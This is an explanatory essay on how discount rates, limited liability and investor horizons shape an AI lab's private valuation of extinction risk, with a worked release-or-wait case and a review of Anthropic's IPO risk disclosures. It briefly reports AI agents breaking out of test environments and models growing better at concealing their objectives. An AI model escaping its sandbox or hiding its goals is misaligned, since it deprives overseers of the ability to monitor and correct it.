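# Discount rates, fat tails and the private valuation of AI extinction risk

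## The risk, the two kinds of discount rate and a worked case

Discounting means counting a future gain or loss for less than the same gain or loss today. Companies discount when they decide whether to build a factory or launch a product, and governments discount when they decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. They seldom use the same rate, but for most decisions the difference matters only to accountants and economists. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case, because some of the people who build the most powerful systems believe that those systems could kill everyone. A company that develops them (a "lab", in the industry's usage) has to decide when to release the next one, and a government has to decide whether to make the lab wait. The two may agree on the probability of disaster and still decide differently, partly because they discount at different rates and partly for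 other reasons, such as whose deaths each of them counts.

### How likely people think extinction is

Extinction strictly means the death of every human being. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (May 2026) distinguishes it from depressions and wars because a society can recover from those. People often use the word more loosely. The industry uses "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by the term, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

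Specialists had discussed such numbers for years before a mass audience noticed them in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at two leading AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and many readers took Hubinger's reply, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, for either a blunder or fear marketing. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies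 rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he described as "ridiculously high".

Other individual estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, said 10% to 20% in August 2026. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*,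 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments on poor design and oversight.

Some of the best-known figures do not measure extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the week of the dispute, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

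Surveys draw on more people and mostly produce lower figures. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The psychologist Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the 1,321 answers to one version of the question, which asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk also asked 241 AI models, whose answers settled around 10%, but he thinks the answers probably reflect what humans have published.

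Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, among others, objects to the wording of such questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and simply asked, in one question, what worried them most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered "our survey suggests not". The two findings can both be true, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number and still mention something else first when asked about worries. But the second survey does undercut any claim that the typical AI researcher is preoccupied with extinction.

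Professional forecasters generally give lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the highest median estimate of any group for the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 4.75% (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Catastrophe" there means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, so the same experts' estimate for extinction ought to be lower.

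The time limits differ as much as the outcomes do. To compare the probabilities, we can convert them to hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the risk is steady, a 10% chance over ten years is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, since 0.9895 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.9. The same 10% spread over the years to 2100 is about 0.14% a year. Williams's 70% in three years is 33% a year. The 5% median cannot be converted because the question had no time limit.

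None of these numbers is a measured frequency like an airline's accident rate, which rests on a century of flights. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so nobody can have a track record of predicting one. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who states such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

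The criticism is sound enough to rule out treating 5% or 10% as a finding, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the risk. A lab that releases a system, or a government that allows the release, acts as if the risk were small enough to accept, even if nobody writes down a figure. The speaker in the Australian Treasury lecture takes a similar position, conceding that the probabilities lie outside ordinary actuarial methods but arguing that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to assess the loss. A probability can still serve as an assumption, provided that readers can change it and see how the result changes.

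### Present value

The arithmetic of discounting rests on one formula. If F is an amount due in t years and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which one marks down the future, then the present value is

PV = F / (1 + r)^t

Someone who can earn 5% a year can turn $61.39 into $100 in ten years. A reliable promise of $100 in ten years is therefore worth $61.39 to that person now. The table gives the present value of $100 at three rates.

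| Discount rate | $100 due in 10 years | $100 due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $87.02 | $24.90 |
| 5% | $61.39 | $0.76 |
| 12% | $32.20 | $0.0012 |

Over ten years, the lowest rate gives a value 2.7 times that of the highest. Over a century, it gives a value about 20,800 times that of the highest, and at 12% the $100 is worth about an eighth of a cent. Small differences between rates compound over time, so the choice of rate matters most for the most distant consequences.

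Economists commonly discount at 3% to 5% a year, according to the Australian Treasury lecture. The speaker shows that if we discounted lives at 5%, one life 500 years ago, such as Christopher Columbus's, would count for more than the 8 billion lives today. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. The usual reasons for discounting money are that we can invest it and that people in the future will probably be richer, but neither is a reason to care less whether those people are alive.

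### Private and social rates

A company's discount rate starts from its cost of capital, the average yearly return that its lenders and shareholders require. A firm that raises half its money from lenders at 6% and half from shareholders who expect 12% has a cost of capital of 9%, ignoring taxes. Many firms require a higher return than this from any particular project, and the minimum they will accept is called the hurdle rate. Firms use both rates to judge whether their investors' money would do better elsewhere.

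The social discount rate is the one used to judge a policy for society as a whole. Economists often build it up from the Ramsey rule, which combines impatience with the expected growth of incomes. The impatience part, pure time preference, marks down welfare only because it comes later. It appears in the standard expression for a society's welfare over time, which the Treasury lecture adapts to extinction:

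W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the welfare people get from it, and ρ is pure time preference. The integral adds up welfare from now on, and E takes the average over possible futures. The last factor, S_t, equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers c_t for a few years, whereas extinction sets S_t to zero permanently and so removes every later term from the sum. The size of that loss depends heavily on ρ, because ρ sets the weight given to later welfare.

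Climate economics is the nearest model for this kind of calculation, because climate economists have long had to price damage that is distant, uncertain and possibly unlimited. They disagree about the social discount rate and about fat tails (probability distributions whose extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse), and the argument about AI includes similar disputes over both.

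A private and a social calculation would still differ if both used the same discount rate, because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. A lab's owners collect the profits from a release but are only a tiny fraction of the 8 billion people exposed to the risk. Later generations are in an even weaker position because, according to the Treasury lecture, they cannot vote, bargain or sue. Caution also benefits others, since a lab that spends money on making its system safer protects its rivals and their customers as well as its own.

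### The worked case

A simple example can separate these causes. A lab has a powerful new system ready and can either release it now or spend a year making it safer first. If the system succeeds, the lab is worth $1 trillion. That order of magnitude is realistic, because Axios reported during the September dispute that Anthropic's coming share sale could value the company at $2 trillion.

| | Release now | Wait one year |
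|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 4% |
| Chance that the system succeeds | 95% | 96% |
| Value of the lab at release, if the system succeeds | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| When profits start | now | a year later |

The $1 trillion is the value, at the moment of release, of all future profits. Waiting only delays these profits by a year. This assumes that no competitor takes the market in the meantime and that none releases a dangerous system of its own. Both assumptions make waiting look better than it would to a real lab.

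If extinction happens, it happens at release, before the lab has earned anything. The lab's owners therefore do worse than in a slower catastrophe, where they might have some years of profit first. Because the disaster is either immediate or one year away, nobody can discount it away as a remote event. Discounting can still reduce the value placed on the profits and the long future that extinction would cut off.

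The worked case assumes that either the system succeeds or everyone dies, which leaves out commercial failure, partial catastrophe and permanent disempowerment. It also assumes that nothing else threatens humanity during the year of waiting. It initially omits the system's benefits to its users, which a government would certainly want to count.

The probabilities are also assumptions. The 5% matches the median in the survey of AI researchers, but they were estimating the risk of extinction or disempowerment from all future AI, whereas the case assigns the whole 5% to a single release. The drop to 4% has even less support, because the published figures are guesses at the total risk, not at how much of it a year of safety work would remove.

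## The discount rates and time horizons of firms and investors

In the worked case, a year of safety work delays $1 trillion of profits by a year. The cost to the lab's owners depends on the discount rate they apply. Companies commonly apply rates well above their cost of capital. These rates reflect several things besides impatience, though critics of business have long taken them as a sign that firms care too little about the future. We need to separate impatience from the other factors before comparing a company's discount rate with a government's.

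### From the cost of capital to the hurdle rate

A firm starts from what its investors require. The cost of debt is the easy half, because the firm can read it off the interest rates on its loans and bonds. The cost of equity, meaning the return that shareholders require, appears in no contract, so the firm has to estimate it. A common method is the capital asset pricing model:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × market risk premium

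The risk-free rate is the interest on safe government debt. The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general. Beta measures how strongly one firm's shares move with the market. A share with a beta of 1.6 tends to rise or fall by 1.6% when the market moves by 1%. If government debt pays 4% and the premium is 5%, the shareholders of such a firm require a return of 4% + 1.6 × 5% = 12%.

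The cost of capital weights the two by how much of the firm's money comes from each source. Interest payments reduce a firm's tax bill, so the full formula includes the tax rate:

cost of capital = debt share × (1 − tax rate) × cost of debt + equity share × cost of equity

With a tax rate of 20%, the 9% in the earlier example (half the money at 6%, half at 12%) falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 6% + 0.5 × 12% = 8.4%.

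According to the textbooks, the firm should accept every project that returns more than 8.4%, provided the project is about as risky as the rest of its business, because its investors could not do better elsewhere at the same risk. In practice, most firms set a higher hurdle rate.

### What firms require in practice

The best evidence on the size of that margin comes from *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), which uses transcripts of conference calls where managers of listed companies answer questions from analysts and investors. From roughly 400,000 calls between 2002 and 2021, Gormsen and Huber selected 74,000 paragraphs that mentioned a relevant term and a percentage. Research assistants read these paragraphs and recorded a hurdle rate only if a manager stated a minimum required return. In early 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at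 "about 9 or 9.5 percent" and its hurdle rate at 15%.

The resulting dataset covers about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries, and 1,284 of the firms gave a hurdle rate. These rates averaged 15.7%, and the middle 90% ran from 8% to 27.5%. The firms' estimates of their own cost of capital averaged 8.4%.

The difference of more than seven points overstates the margin because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's projected cash flows and demand a higher return to compensate. In the 15% of cases where Gormsen and Huber could be certain that the firm had counted all its overheads, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, which leaves a margin of about three points. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), a later summary of their work, gives the same average margin.

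Hurdle rates also change slowly. When a firm's cost of capital moves by one percentage point, its hurdle rate on average does not move within two years. It has moved by about 0.25 points after three to four years, and by about 0.6 after more than twelve. Around 70% of firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital within two years, but fewer than 20% revise the hurdle rate, so ignorance of the change cannot explain the delay. The cost of capital fell during most of the period, so the margin between the two rates grew. Among American firms it rose from about 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

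On 123 calls, managers explained why they kept the hurdle rate high or stable. In 59% of cases, they argued that doing so creates value for shareholders by keeping investment disciplined. The packaging company Ball, for instance, kept its rate at 9% although its cost of capital had fallen below 6%. Another 33% cited risk. Some firms also have limited money to invest. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan required 15% because it wanted to pay for investments and dividends out of its own cash flow, and so could afford only the best projects.

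Gormsen and Huber also point to market power, an explanation that managers are less likely to volunteer. A firm with few competitors can turn down profitable projects without losing ground to them. Firms that already had the most market power around 2002 account for most of the growth in the margin since then, while firms with little market power let their hurdle rates fall.

These figures are only a starting point for estimating an AI lab's discount rate. The sample consists of listed companies, most of them large, and ends in 2021, before the AI boom. Only about 1% of the calls contained a hurdle rate, although the firms that gave one resemble other listed firms in profitability and bankruptcy risk.

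### How much of the rate is impatience

A firm with a cost of capital of 8.4% that adds a three-point margin has a hurdle rate of about 11.4%. Only 4 points of this compensate its investors for waiting, since they could earn 4% on government debt with little risk. Even that overstates their impatience, because part of the 4% makes up for expected inflation. Another 4.4 points compensate them for risk (after the tax saving on debt), and managers add the remaining 3. The same person may accept 4% on a government bond but require an expected 12% on a share because the share is riskier, even though they are equally patient about both.

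Venture capital, which supplies money to young companies in return for part ownership, is an extreme example. Suppose an investor wants to earn an average of 10% a year over five years and expects half of the companies to fail and return nothing. The surviving companies then have to earn 26% a year to make up for the failures. An investor who demands a 26% return from every company may therefore be no more impatient than one who accepts 10% from a safer business.

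A venture fund usually has to return money to its backers after about ten years, whatever discount rate its managers use. Tripling the money in ten years takes a return of 11.6% a year, but a fund that invests halfway through its life has only five years left and needs 24.6%. A fund can in principle sell its stake to someone with a longer horizon, though its return then depends on what that buyer will pay.

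Because a discount rate can reflect both waiting and risk, anyone who values a dangerous AI system may count its risk twice. The worked case already includes the chance of failure separately, as 5% or 4%, so the lab would make this mistake if it also raised its discount rate because the system might fail. The appropriate private rate for the case is therefore the cost of capital, with no margin added for the chance of disaster.

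### Returns and lifetimes in AI investment

AI companies now invest so much that their required returns are a matter of public interest. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. He reports that the combined capital investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle exceeded $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. Their projected investment for 2026 is more than $800 billion, which would exceed their combined cash flow from operations for the first time. The companies increasingly depend on outside lenders and investors for the rest.

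Companies disclose more about how long their equipment lasts than about the return they require from it. According to an account of its chief executive's latest letter to shareholders, Amazon puts the useful life of its data centres at more than 30 years and that of its chips, servers and networking equipment at five to six years. It pays for these assets six months to two years before it can start billing customers. When Amazon announced about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, it promised a "strong long-term return on invested capital" but gave no figure.

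Most of the published return figures come from analysts. According to 李's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates a return on invested capital of about 31% for a cloud company that rents out AI chips. For a company that sells access to its own AI models, the estimate is 46% if it owns the computers and 25% if it rents them. These figures compare one year's after-tax operating profit with the money invested. A hurdle rate applies to the return over a project's whole life, so a project that returns 31% in one good year may still fall short of a 15% hurdle if its chips become worthless early.

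CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI. 中财网's *AI数据中心IRR超资本成本 核心融资结构稳健* (2026) puts the return over the life of a typical CoreWeave project at 15.3%, against a cost of capital of about 11.8%. The gap of about 3.5 points is close to the usual margin between hurdle rates and the cost of capital in the conference-call data. But the 15.3% is an analyst's forecast that assumes customers sign long contracts, and CoreWeave's own hurdle rate could be lower.

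Nobody knows how long the chips will remain useful. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), puts the average life at around seven years, though it says some people in the industry expect as little as three. The venture investor Tunguz estimates the revenue needed to cover the cost of the chips, assuming $431 billion of spending on AI equipment, a profit margin of 60% before depreciation and interest, and borrowing costs of 5%. Their owners would need $180 billion a year if the chips last five years and $276 billion if they last three.

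His 5% rate includes no return for shareholders. At 15%, the same calculation raises the five-year figure to about $251 billion. Tripling the required return therefore has a smaller effect than shortening the chips' life by two years. An owner of AI chips has to think in terms of a few years even with a very low discount rate. Delay is also expensive, because a chip that stands idle for one year out of five loses a fifth of its useful life. The worked case omits this cost because a lab that postpones a release can usually use its chips for other work.

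Investors in the labs themselves look at revenue forecasts. The best-documented example is Anthropic's share offering in November 2026. Wang reports in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that in August bankers and investors were valuing the company at a multiple of its projected revenue for 2028. Two people familiar with Anthropic's finances said its own unpublished projection was $190 billion to $200 billion, compared with an annual rate of $47 billion in May. Investors had also used 2028 forecasts for the chipmaker Cerebras and forecasts as far ahead as 2029 for SpaceX, but Wang describes a two-year horizon as further than Wall Street commonly looks.

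### A loan for a hundred years

At the other extreme, Google's parent company Alphabet borrowed £1 billion in February 2026 at a fixed interest rate of 6.125% and does not have to repay it until 2126, according to a notice by its lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). Investors wanted to buy almost ten times as much. RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges* lists life insurers, pension funds and endowments as the typical buyers of such bonds, since they have obligations that are decades away. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997.

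Most of the 100-year bond's value comes from its early interest payments, so its buyers need not have a horizon of a century. At 6.125%, interest from the first 30 years made up about 83% of the bond's value at issue, while the £100 due in 2126 was worth only 26 pence. A banker quoted by RTÉ said that the bond was not much riskier than a 30-year one if interest rates changed. On the same day, Alphabet sold bonds due in 2058 at 5.875%, so buyers asked only a quarter of a percentage point more to wait another 68 years.

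Some investors found even this too long. Rob Skelton of the pensions consultancy First Actuarial told Gerrard, of Pensions Expert, that most British schemes with guaranteed pensions will have nobody left to pay in 100 years, because their youngest members are now around 50. Barry Jones of Isio, another consultancy, said it was "quite hard" to assess a company's creditworthiness over a period when nobody can know what the world will look like.

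The buyers' commitment is also weaker than the maturity date suggests, because they can sell. Someone who bought the bond in February and sold it in July held it for five months and lost money. *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the bond had lost more than 7% of its value by July, after war in Iran raised fears of inflation and investors became more doubtful about the big technology companies' earnings. The bond pays a fixed amount of interest, so its price falls when investors can get more elsewhere.

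### Are firms and investors short-sighted?

Critics accuse firms of short-termism, meaning that they pass up projects that would pay off in the long run because they or their shareholders want results sooner. High hurdle rates are the main evidence for this. Earlier surveys found similar rates, including a survey of the heads of large American companies that the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers published in 1995. Gormsen and Huber also find evidence in the conference calls that hurdle rates affect what firms do. When a firm raises its hurdle rate by one percentage point, its investment rate is 0.8 points lower the following year. Earlier research found that by 2019 American firms had accumulated an investment shortfall of about 20% of the country's capital stock, relative to what economists would have expected from share prices. The growing margin is large enough to explain most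 of this shortfall.

Managers defend the margin as prudence, and they may well be sincere, but a fixed margin reduces the present value of distant profits far more than that of near ones. Raising the discount rate from 8.4% to 11.4% cuts the present value of $100 due in three years by about 8%, and that of $100 due in 30 years by more than half. A firm that adds three points to every project's discount rate therefore favours quick returns, even if nobody in the firm is impatient.

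Investors in AI, however, seem willing to wait. Anthropic was on course for its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million, when its backers were aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion or more. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings to justify its $2 trillion*, calculates that the company would need yearly profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to match the average price-to-earnings ratio of the large technology companies in the Nasdaq 100 index. A valuation that uses a 2028 forecast can still depend on profits from later years. A price of $2 trillion is about ten times the revenue projected for 2028, so even with no costs, Anthropic would need about ten years at that level to earn the price back. Investors did buy the shares, and the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading in November.

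This is good evidence against the claim that shareholders will not pay for distant profits. It is weaker evidence that they are patient, because fast growth can produce a high price just as well as a low discount rate. If a company pays out all its profits and these grow at a steady rate, the share price follows a simple formula:

price = next year's profit / (discount rate − growth rate)

A price of 40 times next year's profit implies that buyers' discount rate is 2.5 percentage points above the growth rate they expect. They may discount at 5% and expect growth of 2.5%, or discount at 10% and expect growth of 7.5%. The price alone does not show whether it reflects a low discount rate or high expected growth, and buyers of AI shares certainly expect high growth.

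The two sides are also partly describing different people, so both findings can be true. The conference-call evidence concerns managers, who often demand higher returns than their investors do, while the share-price evidence concerns investors. The charge of short-termism is therefore fairly well supported for large established companies up to 2021. It is much less convincing for the AI industry, where managers are spending more than their companies' entire cash flow on projects that may take years to pay off.

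### The price of a year's delay

For each rate, the table gives the cost of receiving the lab's $1 trillion in the worked case a year late. The last column assumes a constant yearly profit that continues forever and gives the share of its present value that comes from profits more than 30 years away.

| Discount rate | Cost of a one-year delay | Share of value beyond 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (government debt in the example) | $38 billion | 31% |
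| 8.4% (average cost of capital) | $77 billion | 8.9% |
| 12% (shareholders in the example) | $107 billion | 3.3% |
| 15.7% (average stated hurdle rate) | $136 billion | 1.3% |

A young lab raises much of its money from shareholders and its prospects are uncertain, so 12% is a more realistic discount rate for it than 8.4%. At 12%, a year's delay costs the owners about $107 billion if the system succeeds. The delay also raises their chance of owning a lab worth $1 trillion by one percentage point, which is worth about $10 billion. Even at 4%, which compensates investors only for waiting, the delay costs the owners nearly four times what they gain.

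A high discount rate also gives the lab in the worked case a reason to hurry. The lab has already built its system and only has to decide when the profits start, and a high rate makes later profits worth less today. The same rate would make a firm more cautious about building a factory, because the costs come first and the profits later.

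## How a lab's own accounts treat extinction

The owners weigh the delay against what they would lose if the release killed everyone, themselves included. On paper, that loss is $1 trillion, the value of the lab. This is so little for human extinction that releasing now is better for the shareholders at almost any discount rate.

### The shareholders' sum

Releasing now gives the owners a 95% chance of $1 trillion, which is worth $950 billion on average. Waiting gives them a 96% chance of the same sum a year later. At a discount rate of 12%, the value of waiting is

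0.96 × $1,000 billion / 1.12 = $857 billion

The owners are therefore $93 billion better off if the lab releases now. The table repeats the calculation at other rates. Its last column gives the smallest risk of extinction that would justify a year's wait if the wait removed that risk entirely.

| Discount rate | Release now | Wait one year | Smallest risk worth a year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $950 billion | $947 billion | 1.4% |
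| 4% | $950 billion | $923 billion | 3.8% |
| 8.4% | $950 billion | $886 billion | 7.7% |
| 12% | $950 billion | $857 billion | 10.7% |
| 15.7% | $950 billion | $830 billion | 13.6% |

Releasing now is worth more than waiting at every rate in the table, even 1.4%. Waiting would be worth more only at a rate below 1.05%, because a 96% chance is worth only 1.05% more than a 95% chance. Investors would have little reason to buy shares for that return when government debt pays 4%.

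The last column follows from a simple rule. Let V be the value of the lab, p the risk of extinction and r the discount rate. Releasing now is worth (1 − p)V. Waiting is worth V / (1 + r) if it removes the whole risk, so it is the better choice when

p > r / (1 + r)

At a 12% discount rate, the threshold is 10.7%. Owners who put the risk of extinction at 10% would still do better financially to release at once, even if a year's work could remove all of that risk.

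In the worked case, the year removes only part of the risk. If it lowers the risk from p to q, owners with discount rate r gain by waiting when p − q > r(1 − p). At a 12% discount rate and an initial risk of 5%, the risk would have to fall by 11.4 percentage points, but it can fall by at most 5. The discount rate matters more when safety work achieves more. If the year removed the entire 5%, owners would wait at a discount rate of 4% but not at 8.4%.

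At a 12% discount rate, the owners in the worked case would accept a delay of about 34 days to cut the extinction risk from 5% to 4%, and about 165 days to eliminate it. Their own interest therefore supports some safety work, provided it takes only weeks or months.

### Why the loss stops at $1 trillion

In a lab's own accounts, extinction costs the owners exactly as much as an ordinary bankruptcy, partly because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors and victims cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings. The company can pay no more than it has.

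Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the damages they owe "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

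The version of the model in Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the distortion easy to see. Let x be the cost of the care someone takes, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the person's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) · h

but the person who decides minimises

x + p(x) · min(y, h)

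When assets are smaller than the harm, the second expression counts only part of the harm. The person then takes too little care, and may also take up an activity that does more harm than good. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of this effect.

The owners of a lab worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, and this cap matters only in very large disasters. Suppose the lab's system might cause an accident that costs other people $100 billion, and that the courts would make the lab pay in full. The owners would then spend up to $1 billion to reduce the chance of the accident by one percentage point. They would spend up to $10 billion if the accident cost $1 trillion, and still only $10 billion if it cost $10 trillion. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The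 damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

Extinction would leave no victims to sue and no court to hear them. The owners would lose $1 trillion only because their customers would be dead. They would pay up to $10 billion to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the same as for the $1 trillion accident, and none of that amount would reflect anyone else's loss. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicts that AI companies will also spend too little on preventing harm to future generations, who cannot penalise them.

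The prospect of paying damages can therefore make a lab more careful about accidents that people survive, though only for damages up to roughly the lab's value. It gives the lab no additional reason to avoid extinction.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing the risks to buyers. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages dealt with risks. SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, had used 38 of more than 250 pages for risks in its own prospectus.

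Anthropic's SEC filing includes extinction among its risks. Anthropic reported concerns "both within our organization" and among outsiders that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also conceded that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got round them, and it expected some dangers to become harder to detect. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

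Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic also doubted insurers' expertise and listed extra safety testing as a possible threat to its competitive position.

Anthropic consistently described these dangers in terms of their effect on the company. A safety incident, for example, could bring regulation or damage its reputation and so "adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counted AI's risks to its shareholders but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. This objection applies partly to prospectuses in general, since their purpose is to inform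 investors. But it fairly describes the accounts that a lab's owners see, where extinction appears, as in the worked case, as the loss of the business.

Chakravorti thinks Anthropic owes the public more because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the benefit to the broader public. Delaware law also requires the company to report regularly on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". The duty to balance lets directors choose the $857 billion option over the $950 billion one, but it does not specify how many dollars of profit a given reduction in extinction risk is worth.

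In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the sharper complaint that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it understates both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The sentence ABC News quotes supports him on the wording, since Anthropic attributes the concern to unnamed people and does not state its own view. The length of the warnings is weak evidence against him, because a company has a legal interest in listing every conceivable risk, and a long list can hide the most important one.

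### Owners also have lives and other assets

The private valuation leaves out shareholders' desire to stay alive. It also leaves out the other assets many of them own, which extinction would make worthless. If shareholders take these losses into account, they may prefer to wait.

Diversified investors have the simplest reason to want the lab to wait, because it is purely financial. Waiting costs an investor 9.3% of the value of their stake in the lab but adds one percentage point to the chance that everything else they own survives. An investor whose other wealth is more than 9.3 times their stake should therefore want the lab to wait. For a saver with $100,000, of which $2,000 is in the lab, waiting costs $186 on the lab's shares and adds $980 to the expected value of the rest. The result could change if an early release also raised the value of the saver's other shares, which is plausible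 for a technology that many companies would use.

The lab's staff have more at stake in the company and may care more about their own survival than about their savings. An employee with $1 million in shares would have to give up about $93,000 to reduce their own chance of dying by one percentage point, and the same sum would buy an equal reduction for their family. Many people would accept that. A founder with $10 billion in shares would have to give up $929 million for the same reduction. Rich people generally pay more for safety, but few have faced a price that high.

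A problem for this argument is that the people with the most to gain from a release also tend to have the most control over it. Diversified savers have the best financial reason to wait but almost no say in the decision. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. With the employees' support, the founders can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee the company. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes Anthropic's warning that ordinary voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors.

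Fear of death does not reliably stop people from taking deadly risks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that many people have risked their lives for power, glory, an ideology or scientific discovery, and expects that some people who deploy AI may knowingly accept a real chance of dying. They may also believe that a rival would release a similar system anyway, in which case waiting would not protect them.

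Some owners may also care about strangers. Suppose they count an extra loss of H dollars if the release causes extinction, and discount it at 12% like everything else. Releasing now is then worth $950 billion − 0.05H, and waiting is worth ($960 billion − 0.04H) / 1.12. Waiting is worth more only if H exceeds $6.5 trillion, or about $810 for each of the 8 billion people alive. At a discount rate of 1.4%, H would need to exceed only $308 billion, or about $39 a person.

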